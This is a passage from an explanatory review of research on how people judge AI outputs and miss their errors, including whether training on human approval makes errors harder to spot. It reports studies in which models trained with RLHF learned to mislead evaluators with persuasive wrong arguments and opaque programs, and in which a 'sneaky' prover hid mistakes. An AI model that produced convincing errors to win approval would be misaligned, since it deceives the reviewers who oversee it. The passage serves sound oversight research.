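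A reviewer who can look things up or pass an item to a specialist would still benefit from knowing which answers to doubt, but a model's hedging helps only if it is more common on answers that are likely to be wrong. In the full set of altered responses, where the phrases bore no relation to accuracy, participants were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations. A model that hedges at random, or hedges everything, would not help reviewers decide which answers to check.

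### Completeness and references

An answer can also mislead by looking well researched. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three evaluators assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. The evaluators tended to favour long, dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One complained that a response was "too brief" although it was clear and complete. They rarely objected to irrelevant material, such as a chatbot's suggestion of cherry blossom festivals for a mid-May trip to Japan, even though the chatbot mentioned at the end of its answer that the blossom is usually over by then.

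The last round included some trick questions. One was about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, using other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported a problem. In another answer, Gemini described the outcomes of a summit that never took place and cited credible sources on related topics. A reviewer who checked only that the sources were real would have found no problem.

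This evidence is suggestive at most. The evaluators and the two people who analysed their comments all belonged to the research team, and nobody compared the same answer with and without its references. The evaluators were also inconsistent and sometimes marked down correct, well-sourced answers.

Hosking and colleagues had a much larger group of raters, who also preferred longer answers, but only until the answers became repetitive. Their attention check also suggests how a general impression can affect a specific judgement. They sometimes showed an answer that the model had written to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Reviewers might likewise assume that a thorough-looking answer is accurate, but this check only tested answers that looked bad.

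### Speed and assumed confidence

People also use speed to judge how confident someone else is. In the first of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 participants watched a person and a robot try to pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each choice seemed. Participants rated faster choices as more confident. They also gave the robot an average confidence of 54 out of 100, compared with 46 for the person, even though the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way and neither was faster or more accurate.

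The results were similar when the task was to choose the more populous of two countries, with average ratings of 63 for an algorithm and 59 for a person. Speed clearly affected these ratings, but correctness had no reliable effect overall. On a more subjective task, naming the emotion on a face, participants rated people and algorithms about equally.

The difference seems to come at least partly from beliefs about ability. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm choose correctly 79% of the time and another 54% of the time. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the first as more confident (59 against 55). These beliefs may also affect people's decisions. In another experiment, participants who received advice that contradicted their own choice changed their minds more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than from a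 person.

It's less clear what this means for reviewing. Participants in most of these experiments rated how confident the machine seemed, not how likely it was to be right, and a reviewer can think a system is both confident and wrong. They also watched quick choices between a few options, whereas most reviewers read text.

A quick reply from a chatbot can count against the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people judged answers that arrived after two seconds less thoughtful than those that took 9 to 20 seconds, though some participants began to lose patience after 20 seconds. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants saw a chatbot display its "thinking" and often took the time it spent as a sign of effort. Those with an expert-style chatbot described trusting it more.

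*Worth the Wait?* (2026) distinguishes two ways people can interpret a quick answer. They can take its speed as a sign of fluency, which favours quick answers, or of too little deliberation, which favours slow ones. They could also think a quick answer both confident and careless. All these findings concern people's impressions of an answer, not whether they caught its errors, so there is no good reason yet to think that either fast or slow replies raise the false-acceptance rate.

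### When people think an AI wrote it

Readers often prefer a text if they believe a human wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) asked raters to compare human and AI versions of the same kinds of text. Without labels, the raters couldn't tell which was which. In a rephrasing task, the AI texts received 51.2% of the preference score without labels and 68.4% when the researchers falsely labelled them "Human Generated". In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers of literary passages chose the AI version 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

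These readers were clearly critical of AI text, but they were mostly judging style, and marking down a good paragraph because of its label isn't the same as catching an error. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people catch errors. In the study, 505 people rated how logical 32 comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as citing tradition as proof that something works. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label at all.

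On average, participants rated the fallacious comments at 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written, 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 when they were unlabeled. They rated the sound comments at about 3.8 regardless of the label. So the human label made people less critical, but only of the fallacious comments, while the AI label made them no more critical than having no label. People who saw a human label, with or without a mention of AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner and were about as confident in their ratings as everyone else.

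The label "human with AI assistance" had much the same effect as "human", with fallacious comments rated 3.37 on average. This could matter a lot for professionals, because the label accurately describes much of the work that colleagues now send them to check. But the participants rated anonymous comments, and a reviewer who knows the colleague has better information.

These results appear to differ from those of Colombatto and Fleming, whose participants attributed more confidence to machines than to people. The most likely explanation is that people expect machines to be good at finding patterns and recalling facts, but are less impressed by their prose and arguments. If so, reviewers may trust an AI's figures too much and judge its style too harshly.

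### When polish is good evidence

It isn't foolish to treat polish as a sign of quality. People who write clearly about a subject often understand it, and careless authors tend to leave visible signs of carelessness. Polish is useful evidence as long as it is more common in right outputs than in wrong ones. Bayes' rule shows how useful:

P(right | polished) = P(polished | right) × P(right) / [P(polished | right) × P(right) + P(polished | wrong) × P(wrong)]

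Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a system's outputs are right, and that 90% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. Out of 100 outputs, 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones are polished, so a polished output has a 92% chance (72 in 78) of being right. An unpolished output has only a 36% chance. A reviewer who accepted only polished outputs would do quite well.

Now suppose a newer system also gets 80% of its outputs right but writes nearly everything well, with polish in 98% of right outputs and 95% of wrong ones. A reviewer can then infer almost nothing about an output's accuracy from its polish.

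| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that are polished | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong outputs that are polished | 30% | 95% |
| Chance that a polished output is right | 92% | 80.5% |
| False-acceptance rate of a reviewer who accepts whatever is polished | 30% | 95% |

A reviewer who keeps the old rule still feels 92% sure of each polished output, which is about 12 points too confident. The accurate figure is close to the 80% the reviewer could have assumed without reading the output.

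The ratio between the first two rows determines how strongly polish indicates that an output is right. With the older system, polish is three times as common in right outputs as in wrong ones, so seeing it raises the odds that an output is right from 4:1 to 12:1. With the newer system the ratio is only 1.03, so polish barely changes the odds.

If the newer system got 95% of its outputs right, the reviewer's overconfidence would shrink to about three points (98% against a true 95%), but the reviewer would still accept 95% of the wrong outputs.

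Some features of style may indicate accuracy better than others. Hosking and colleagues asked the models for complex or simple language as well as for different tones. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the complex outputs and 25.0% of the simple ones, so complex language may have been a weak sign of accuracy. The crowdworkers hardly responded to it, reporting errors in 4.4% and 5.1% respectively. They trusted assertive text more, although it was no more accurate than ordinary text and possibly less so. These differences are only rough, because there were about 60 outputs of each kind. But they suggest that reviewers don't automatically pick up on the cues that indicate accuracy, and that reading more outputs won't teach them those cues unless they also find out which outputs were right.

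## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot

The raters who help train AI models share other reviewers' weakness for assertive text. If training rewards a model for sounding right, its mistakes may become more convincing without becoming rarer. There is experimental evidence that this can happen, but the best-known study has serious faults, and it's unclear how often it happens in ordinary training.

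### How approval becomes a training signal

RLHF uses a reward model in place of human raters, and raters in place of a proper check of correctness, because each substitute is faster and cheaper. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes true correctness, human approval and the reward model's score, because RLHF directly raises only the score.

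Raters' mistakes carry over to later reviewers. If raters tend to approve answers with many quotations, training will make quotations more common, whether or not they support the answer. Those quotations may well also mislead the people who review the finished model's work.

Some arithmetic shows why this is tempting. The share of outputs that people approve is

approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

where a is the share of outputs that are right, t is the share of right outputs that people accept, and f is the false-acceptance rate. The reviewer in the earlier example approves 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 90% of outputs. Halving the number of wrong outputs would raise approval to 92.5%. Leaving the errors in place, but making them so convincing that the reviewer accepts 90% of them, would raise it to 94%. The worse reviewers are at catching errors, the less a model gains by being right. Which change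 training actually produces depends largely on which is easier to achieve, and a model that can find the right answer may do well simply by giving it.

### More convincing answers and programs

Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects real people's judgement. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a hard problem. The researchers could independently check the answers against the verdicts of several people who had no time limit, and the programs against an average of 34 tests each.

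The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The programming model was therefore trained on a stand-in for human approval, though the stand-in agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

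Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after | False-acceptance rate, before and after |
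|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The false-acceptance rates cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model is unlikely to have simply faced harder questions.

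The evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs were harder to read, so the students reviewing them relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from the untrained model, also wrong, passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

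Evaluators also stated how confident they were, and when judging answers to questions, they accepted more wrong ones with 100% confidence after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, and their payment scheme shows why. For programs, evaluators who claimed 100% confidence earned $9 if their verdict was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Those who claimed 75% earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and those who said they were unsure earned $2. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting to being unsure. For questions, pay didn't depend on confidence. The study is good evidence about which outputs people accepted, but weak evidence about how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

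### Missing stories and shortened passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in this work's code while trying to build on it. In the question-answering task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, but not the story the question was about. It therefore could not check whether an argument was true and could reward only how plausible it sounded.

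The model in training also saw only part of each passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the code cut them to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. If a model can't find the right answer in the text it is given, it can raise its score only by arguing better for a guess.

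They then reran the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking, in which the model's score rose while its accuracy fell, disappeared.

This seriously weakens the original conclusion, but the rerun doesn't show exactly what went wrong. When Chandna and colleagues put both faults back and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking didn't return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to it. The newer model or the instruction to reason first must also have mattered. Their definition of reward hacking is also rather narrow for this purpose, because it excludes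 a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

They didn't rerun the task-specific version, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, even though its reward model also lacked the story. They didn't repeat the human study either. They made only exploratory checks on programming and found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

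According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that limited information was part of the design because human raters face similar limits. A rater with a few minutes can't check a long article against every answer. The original authors also argued that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this, even if the largest laboratories can. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended.

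The reply is partly reasonable about the reward model, since hurried raters do sometimes judge an argument without checking its source, though the evaluators in this study could at least search the passage. It is much less convincing about the model in training. Raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question, and hiding it removes that model's best chance of earning approval honestly. The paper didn't mention either restriction, so readers had good reason to think the setup was more ordinary than it was.

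The finding about people still holds. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained, and most of them individually made more errors, including nine of the ten programmers. This shows that training on a poor stand-in for correctness can produce errors that are harder for people to catch. It doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect, or that the effect would be as large with a competently built reward model. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that systems trained on users' feedback have misled people in practice.

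### Other evidence on preference training

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed two openly available models through several stages of training and measured how well a reader could judge an answer after seeing the model's explanation. One stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

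The clearest change was on school maths problems. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that readers had mistaken for right ones before seeing an explanation. With one model, Tulu, the explanation led readers to reject 71.7% of these answers before the model had preference training but only 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training made bad explanations more fluent, but they didn't test this directly.

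Most of the readers were AI models. In a check with 19 students, the AI and human verdicts agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students did slightly worse with explanations (80.9%) than without them (83.6%). The study supports the worry about preference training, but it can't show how many more errors people would miss.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction with a model and the model's use of empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. This is consistent with the idea that training on human approval makes errors harder to spot, but a rise in misleading language doesn't show how many errors reviewers accept.

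### Correct answers can be hard to check too

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to please raters, but it doesn't guarantee work that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately.

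This seems to conflict with another result from Wen and colleagues, whose models misled people far less when trained on true correctness. But a solution can be hard to follow without being persuasive. A reviewer may reject a solution they can't follow, whereas a persuasive wrong one gets accepted.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, found a similar problem with image descriptions. Ten people caught 70.0% of the errors in an untrained model's descriptions, but 60.0% after the model was trained with rewards only for correctness. The most likely reason is that training removed more of the obvious mistakes, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, than of the subtle ones, such as misnaming a type of hat.

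Errors that are harder to spot can still do less harm overall if there are fewer of them. On a separate set of test questions, the same training cut the model's error rate from 39% to 23%. If people missed 30% of the errors before training and 40% after, undetected errors would fall from about 12 to 9 per hundred outputs. This is only an illustration, because the error rates come from questions and the detection rates from descriptions. But it shows why developers should report both a model's error rate and how often reviewers miss its errors.

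### Training models to produce checkable work

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check by training a large model against a much smaller verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model earns rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it. The researchers then retrain the verifier on these solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and repeat. As the verifier improves, solutions that merely look right should become less likely to convince it.

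The main human study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, again with 45 seconds per solution. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, and the new model solved many more problems. The new model was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the new model and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

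The sneaky role is a reason for some caution, because people in a ten-person pilot became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the model's training went on. The same method can therefore produce a model that is good at hiding mistakes. But participants saw solutions from earlier rounds first, and the pilot lasted a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals, so almost no accuracy was lost. But they didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so it isn't known whether reviewers would catch more errors in them.

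Pang and colleagues instead penalised the model more heavily for errors on questions that people had found hard. To measure difficulty, they had five volunteers judge each claim about an image. An error on a question where 40% of people were right counted three times as much as one where 80% were right. People caught 77.2% of the errors in the resulting model's descriptions, more than before any training, and the model was also more accurate. This is probably the most encouraging result for reviewers so far, but it comes from only ten people and one model. The detection rates also cover only descriptions with errors, so they don't show whether people wrongly rejected more of the accurate ones.

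In Zhu and colleagues' tests, neither rewriting explanations in a different style nor using better-matched statements of confidence consistently helped readers judge answers. Explanations became more useful when the rewriting drew on new information, such as disagreements between several attempts at a maths problem or the results of an outside fact-check.

Kirchner's and Pang's methods both depend on training questions with known answers. Developers have many such questions for school maths but far fewer for legal advice or long reports, where reviewers most need work they can check.

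## Mistaking the AI's competence for one's own

Many people who approve AI-assisted work also helped to produce it. A lawyer may draft a brief with a chatbot and then decide whether it is ready to file, so she is judging her own work as well as the chatbot's. People in this position tend to overestimate how well they have done. It's less clear whether this is because they mistake the AI's knowledge for their own, miss the warning signs that usually come with hard work, or trust a source that is usually right.

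### Explaining a zip

Psychologists knew before chatbots existed that people overrate their understanding. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of how each device works and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

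Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that searching the internet can add to the illusion. Some participants looked up explanations online, and others answered the same questions without searching. Those who had searched then gave higher ratings of their own ability to explain unrelated subjects. Ward similarly found in 2021 that people who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions expected to do better on a later quiz without it than those who hadn't.

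*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) notes that researchers usually explain such findings through transactive memory. People who share the work of remembering with a partner, such as a spouse or a search engine, can lose track of which of them knows what. The evidence for this is uneven. A large replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce one experiment from Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's paper, the best known on the internet and memory, though that experiment didn't test whether people overrate their knowledge.

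These studies measured how much people thought they knew, not whether they could judge a piece of work.

### Law-school questions with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, a team led by Aalto University in Finland, asked people to judge work they had done with AI (*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, released in 2024 and published in the 2026 volume of *Computers in Human Behavior*). In the first of two experiments, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They then estimated how many questions they had got right, how many they would have got right alone, and how many ChatGPT would have got right alone.

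| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Participants' score with ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| Their estimate of that score | 16.50 |
| ChatGPT's score alone, over 100 runs | 13.65 |
| Their estimate of ChatGPT's score alone | 17.74 |
| Their estimate of their own score without ChatGPT | 11.61 |
| Score of 3,543 people in an earlier study without AI | 9.45 |

Participants did better than the people in the earlier study but slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, and they overestimated their score by about 3.5 questions. Their confidence in individual answers was also a weak guide to whether they were right. It averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.62.

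Most participants did little checking. About three-quarters of their messages only repeated the question, and 59% of participants described using ChatGPT in a way the researchers classed as highly trusting.

The first experiment's comparison group came from a different study, so differences between the groups could explain some of the results. The second experiment fixed this by assigning 245 people to work with ChatGPT and 207 to work without it, and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the people with ChatGPT again scored higher and again overestimated their scores.

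The study's questionnaire covered three kinds of AI literacy, and only technical understanding had a reliable link with overestimating one's performance. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Participants also rated their own literacy, so the link may partly reflect a general habit of rating oneself highly. The statement by Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" is therefore too strong. The study still gives some reason to doubt that knowing how AI works makes people better judges of what they produce with it.

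### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, the least skilled people tend to overestimate themselves the most, while the most skilled slightly underestimate themselves. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the original 1999 study, the bottom quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need much the same skill to recognise good work as to produce it. Some critics think the effect is partly a statistical artefact. Some of the lowest scorers were merely unlucky, so their estimates will look too high even if they judge their ability well.

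Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. This claim depends on a statistical model, in which the share of questions that a person believes they got right is

estimated share = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, and Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, so Φ(θ) is the share they actually get right. The bias b is the same for everyone in a group. The noise σ is higher when people's estimates depend less on their skill. Fernandes and colleagues count a group as showing the Dunning-Kruger effect if b is above 0 and σ is above 1. Without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With ChatGPT, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01.

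Under the model, a person who gets 10 questions right would estimate about 11 without AI and 13.4 with it. A person who gets 16 right would estimate 14.5 without AI and 18 with it. So with AI, weak performers overestimate their scores by more, and strong performers go from underestimating their scores to overestimating them.

The effect does not seem to have "vanished" from the raw scores. The 110 people with the lowest scores overestimated by 4.5 questions on average, and the 22 with the highest scores by 1.7. Dolan writes that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts, which is true of b in the model but not of the number of questions. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a person with 16 right answers out of 20 can't overestimate by more than four.

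The study doesn't show that AI cures the Dunning-Kruger effect, which concerns people's own skill, because the researchers didn't measure how well these participants reason without help. Their scores depended largely on ChatGPT's accuracy and on whether they followed its advice. More than half of the group scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher, so performance varied too little for their estimates to reflect much difference. The study also doesn't support the popular view that AI worsens the effect by giving the least able people the most false confidence. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) rejects that view too, and argues that AI improves what people produce much faster than it improves their understanding or their ability to judge themselves.

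### Six questions the AI got wrong

People can avoid a wrong answer by admitting that they don't know, and Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI makes them less willing to do so. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, and in the last experiment its answer appeared whether they wanted it or not. The table covers participants who weren't paid for accuracy. (Payment reduced the effect only partly.)

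| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The researchers chose the questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. It almost always did, and after the first experiment they showed participants recorded wrong answers instead of asking the model live. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, though all three failed on the hardest question. The overall fall in accuracy, from 27.5% to 9.2%, therefore does not measure how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. With a model that was always right, the same deference would have raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

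People with AI attempted more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly alone.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines figures from two experiments as if they described the same people. In experiment 2, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, and "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. In experiment 1b, which didn't measure confidence, those answers fell from 44% to 3%.

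In experiment 2, participants without AI were well calibrated. Their confidence averaged 29.6, and they answered 28% of the questions correctly. With AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points. Participants rated their confidence even after declining to answer, which probably lowered the average in the group without AI. But even if that group had rated every "I don't know" at zero, their confidence in the answers they did give would have averaged only about 36.

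This may have been sensible delegation to a tool that participants believed was reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the tool was unreliable, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. Someone who has usually seen chatbots get such questions right might reasonably be 76% confident in the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. They asked participants how confident they were in their answers, not whether they felt they had known them.

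### Borrowed knowledge, missing difficulty or reasonable trust

If people mistake the AI's knowledge for their own, they should overrate what they could do without it. The Aalto data offer little support for this. Before starting, participants estimated on average that they would get 11.64 of the 20 questions right without ChatGPT. After working through all 20 with it, they estimated 11.61. Some may have repeated their first estimate from memory, but if using ChatGPT had made people feel much cleverer, the average should have risen at least slightly.

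*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also counts against the idea. All five groups in the study, which had 704 participants, underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. The group with ordinary AI help underestimated by 0.53 questions and the group without AI by 0.93. This suggests slightly higher self-assessment after using AI, but the differences among the five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

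Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues that provides some evidence on the other side. People's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. This shows that an AI can affect how people rate themselves when working alone, though not quite that they believe they know what the AI knows. A better experiment would have people work with AI, predict their score on a test without it, and then take the test. To isolate the effect of using AI, a second group would need to read the same answers in an ordinary document.

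The second explanation is that people normally realize a task is beyond their ability when they struggle with it, and AI removes the struggle. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers reduce the signals of difficulty that prompt people to check themselves. This fits the evidence that people judge what they know partly by how easy it feels. Someone who gets a clear paragraph about a contract clause in five seconds may not learn that the clause is hard, as they would have after being stuck on it for twenty minutes.

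Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Explaining Too Much?*. They gave 559 people ten law-school logic questions with AI help. Some saw only the AI's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and some saw its full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

| What participants saw | Score out of 10 | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 |
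| Summary of reasoning, with answer | 6.11 | 8.07 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 |

All three groups overestimated their scores, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. In a further analysis, people who saw reasoning enjoyed the interaction more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate more. Trust was not linked to overestimation in this way. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people mistook a smooth experience for good performance. But participants estimated their scores before rating their enjoyment, so they may have enjoyed the task more because they thought they had done well. The group that saw full reasoning also used a different AI model, so its lower scores are hard to interpret.

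On average, the Aalto participants rated how difficult they found such problems at 5.38 before the task and 5.67 after it, so they didn't report that the work felt easy. Researchers could test more directly whether a lack of difficulty raises people's confidence by giving everyone the same AI answers and the same information about the AI's accuracy, and varying only the work needed to get the answers. If more work lowered confidence without changing what people thought of the AI, the lack of difficulty would be the likely cause.

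The simplest explanation for the Aalto overestimate is that participants reasonably trusted ChatGPT, and this fits the data surprisingly well. On average, they thought ChatGPT alone would get 17.74 questions right. Anyone who believed that and mostly copied its answers would expect to get about 17, and participants' average estimate of their own scores was 16.50. The 17.74 figure isn't entirely reliable, because the answers vary so much that some people must have given numbers above 20. But two of the four performance groups gave much more consistent answers, averaging 17.7 and 18.

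*Explaining Too Much?* used ten questions chosen so that the AI models scored exactly 5 out of 10. An estimate of 8 was too high for those questions, but it might have been about right for ten chosen at random. Gigerenzer's objection to trick questions in research on overconfidence applies equally to questions chosen because an AI gets many of them wrong.

Even so, the trust wasn't entirely reasonable. In the Aalto study, the average estimate of ChatGPT's own score rose from 16.54 before the task to 17.74 after it, although nobody had told participants which answers were right. The estimate rose in the same way in the two groups with consistent answers. Participants had seen only ChatGPT's explanations, which presumably sounded good, so ease may have inflated their trust in the AI rather than their opinion of themselves. To find out how much of the overestimate trust explains, researchers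 could tell people how often the AI gets this kind of question right. If the overestimate then disappeared, neither of the other explanations would be needed.

On present evidence, the errors in the Aalto study probably arose mainly because participants overrated the AI, and only in small part because they overrated themselves. The two mistakes cause reviews to fail in different ways. A reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy will check too little, but can correct the mistake after learning the AI's error rate. A reviewer who wrongly believes they understand the subject may check carefully, find nothing wrong, and approve work they were not able to assess.

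Telling these reviewers apart requires asking separately about their confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) does. Participants planned events, and the second of the two experiments randomly assigned 300 people to work with or without AI advice. Researchers could add a test that participants take without AI to check whether any extra confidence in themselves was justified.

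## What happens when AI helps the reviewer check

Many AI outputs are too long or too specialised for a reviewer to check alone, so researchers have tried giving reviewers an AI assistant. The assistant might search for evidence, suggest answers or break a judgement into smaller questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this approach "amplified oversight" and hope it will let people supervise AI systems that outperform them.

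An assistant improves a review only if it exposes errors that the reviewer would otherwise miss. This is difficult because AI models tend to fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues compared which questions models from two companies got right and wrong, and found a correlation of 0.60 between the two models, but 0.41 between a model and unaided human raters. The raters were slightly less accurate than either model, but they made different mistakes, an advantage they lose if they adopt the assistant's view.

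### Accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong

Overall accuracy can hide this loss. If a model answers a share a of questions correctly, a reviewer's accuracy is

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where r is the reviewer's accuracy on questions the model got right, and w is the reviewer's accuracy on questions it got wrong. Suppose the model is right 65% of the time. A reviewer who copies every answer has an r of 100%, a w of zero and an overall accuracy of 65%. A reviewer who works independently, with an r of 76% and a w of 37%, has an overall accuracy of about 62%. The copier looks better but can't correct any of the model's errors, while the independent reviewer could correct more than a third of them.

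When a question has two possible answers, w is 100% minus the false-acceptance rate. With more than two, a reviewer can reject the model's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so w understates how many errors the reviewer notices.

### More agreement, fewer corrections

The largest study to split accuracy this way is the one Shi and colleagues released in October 2026. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets. They decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user would prefer. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

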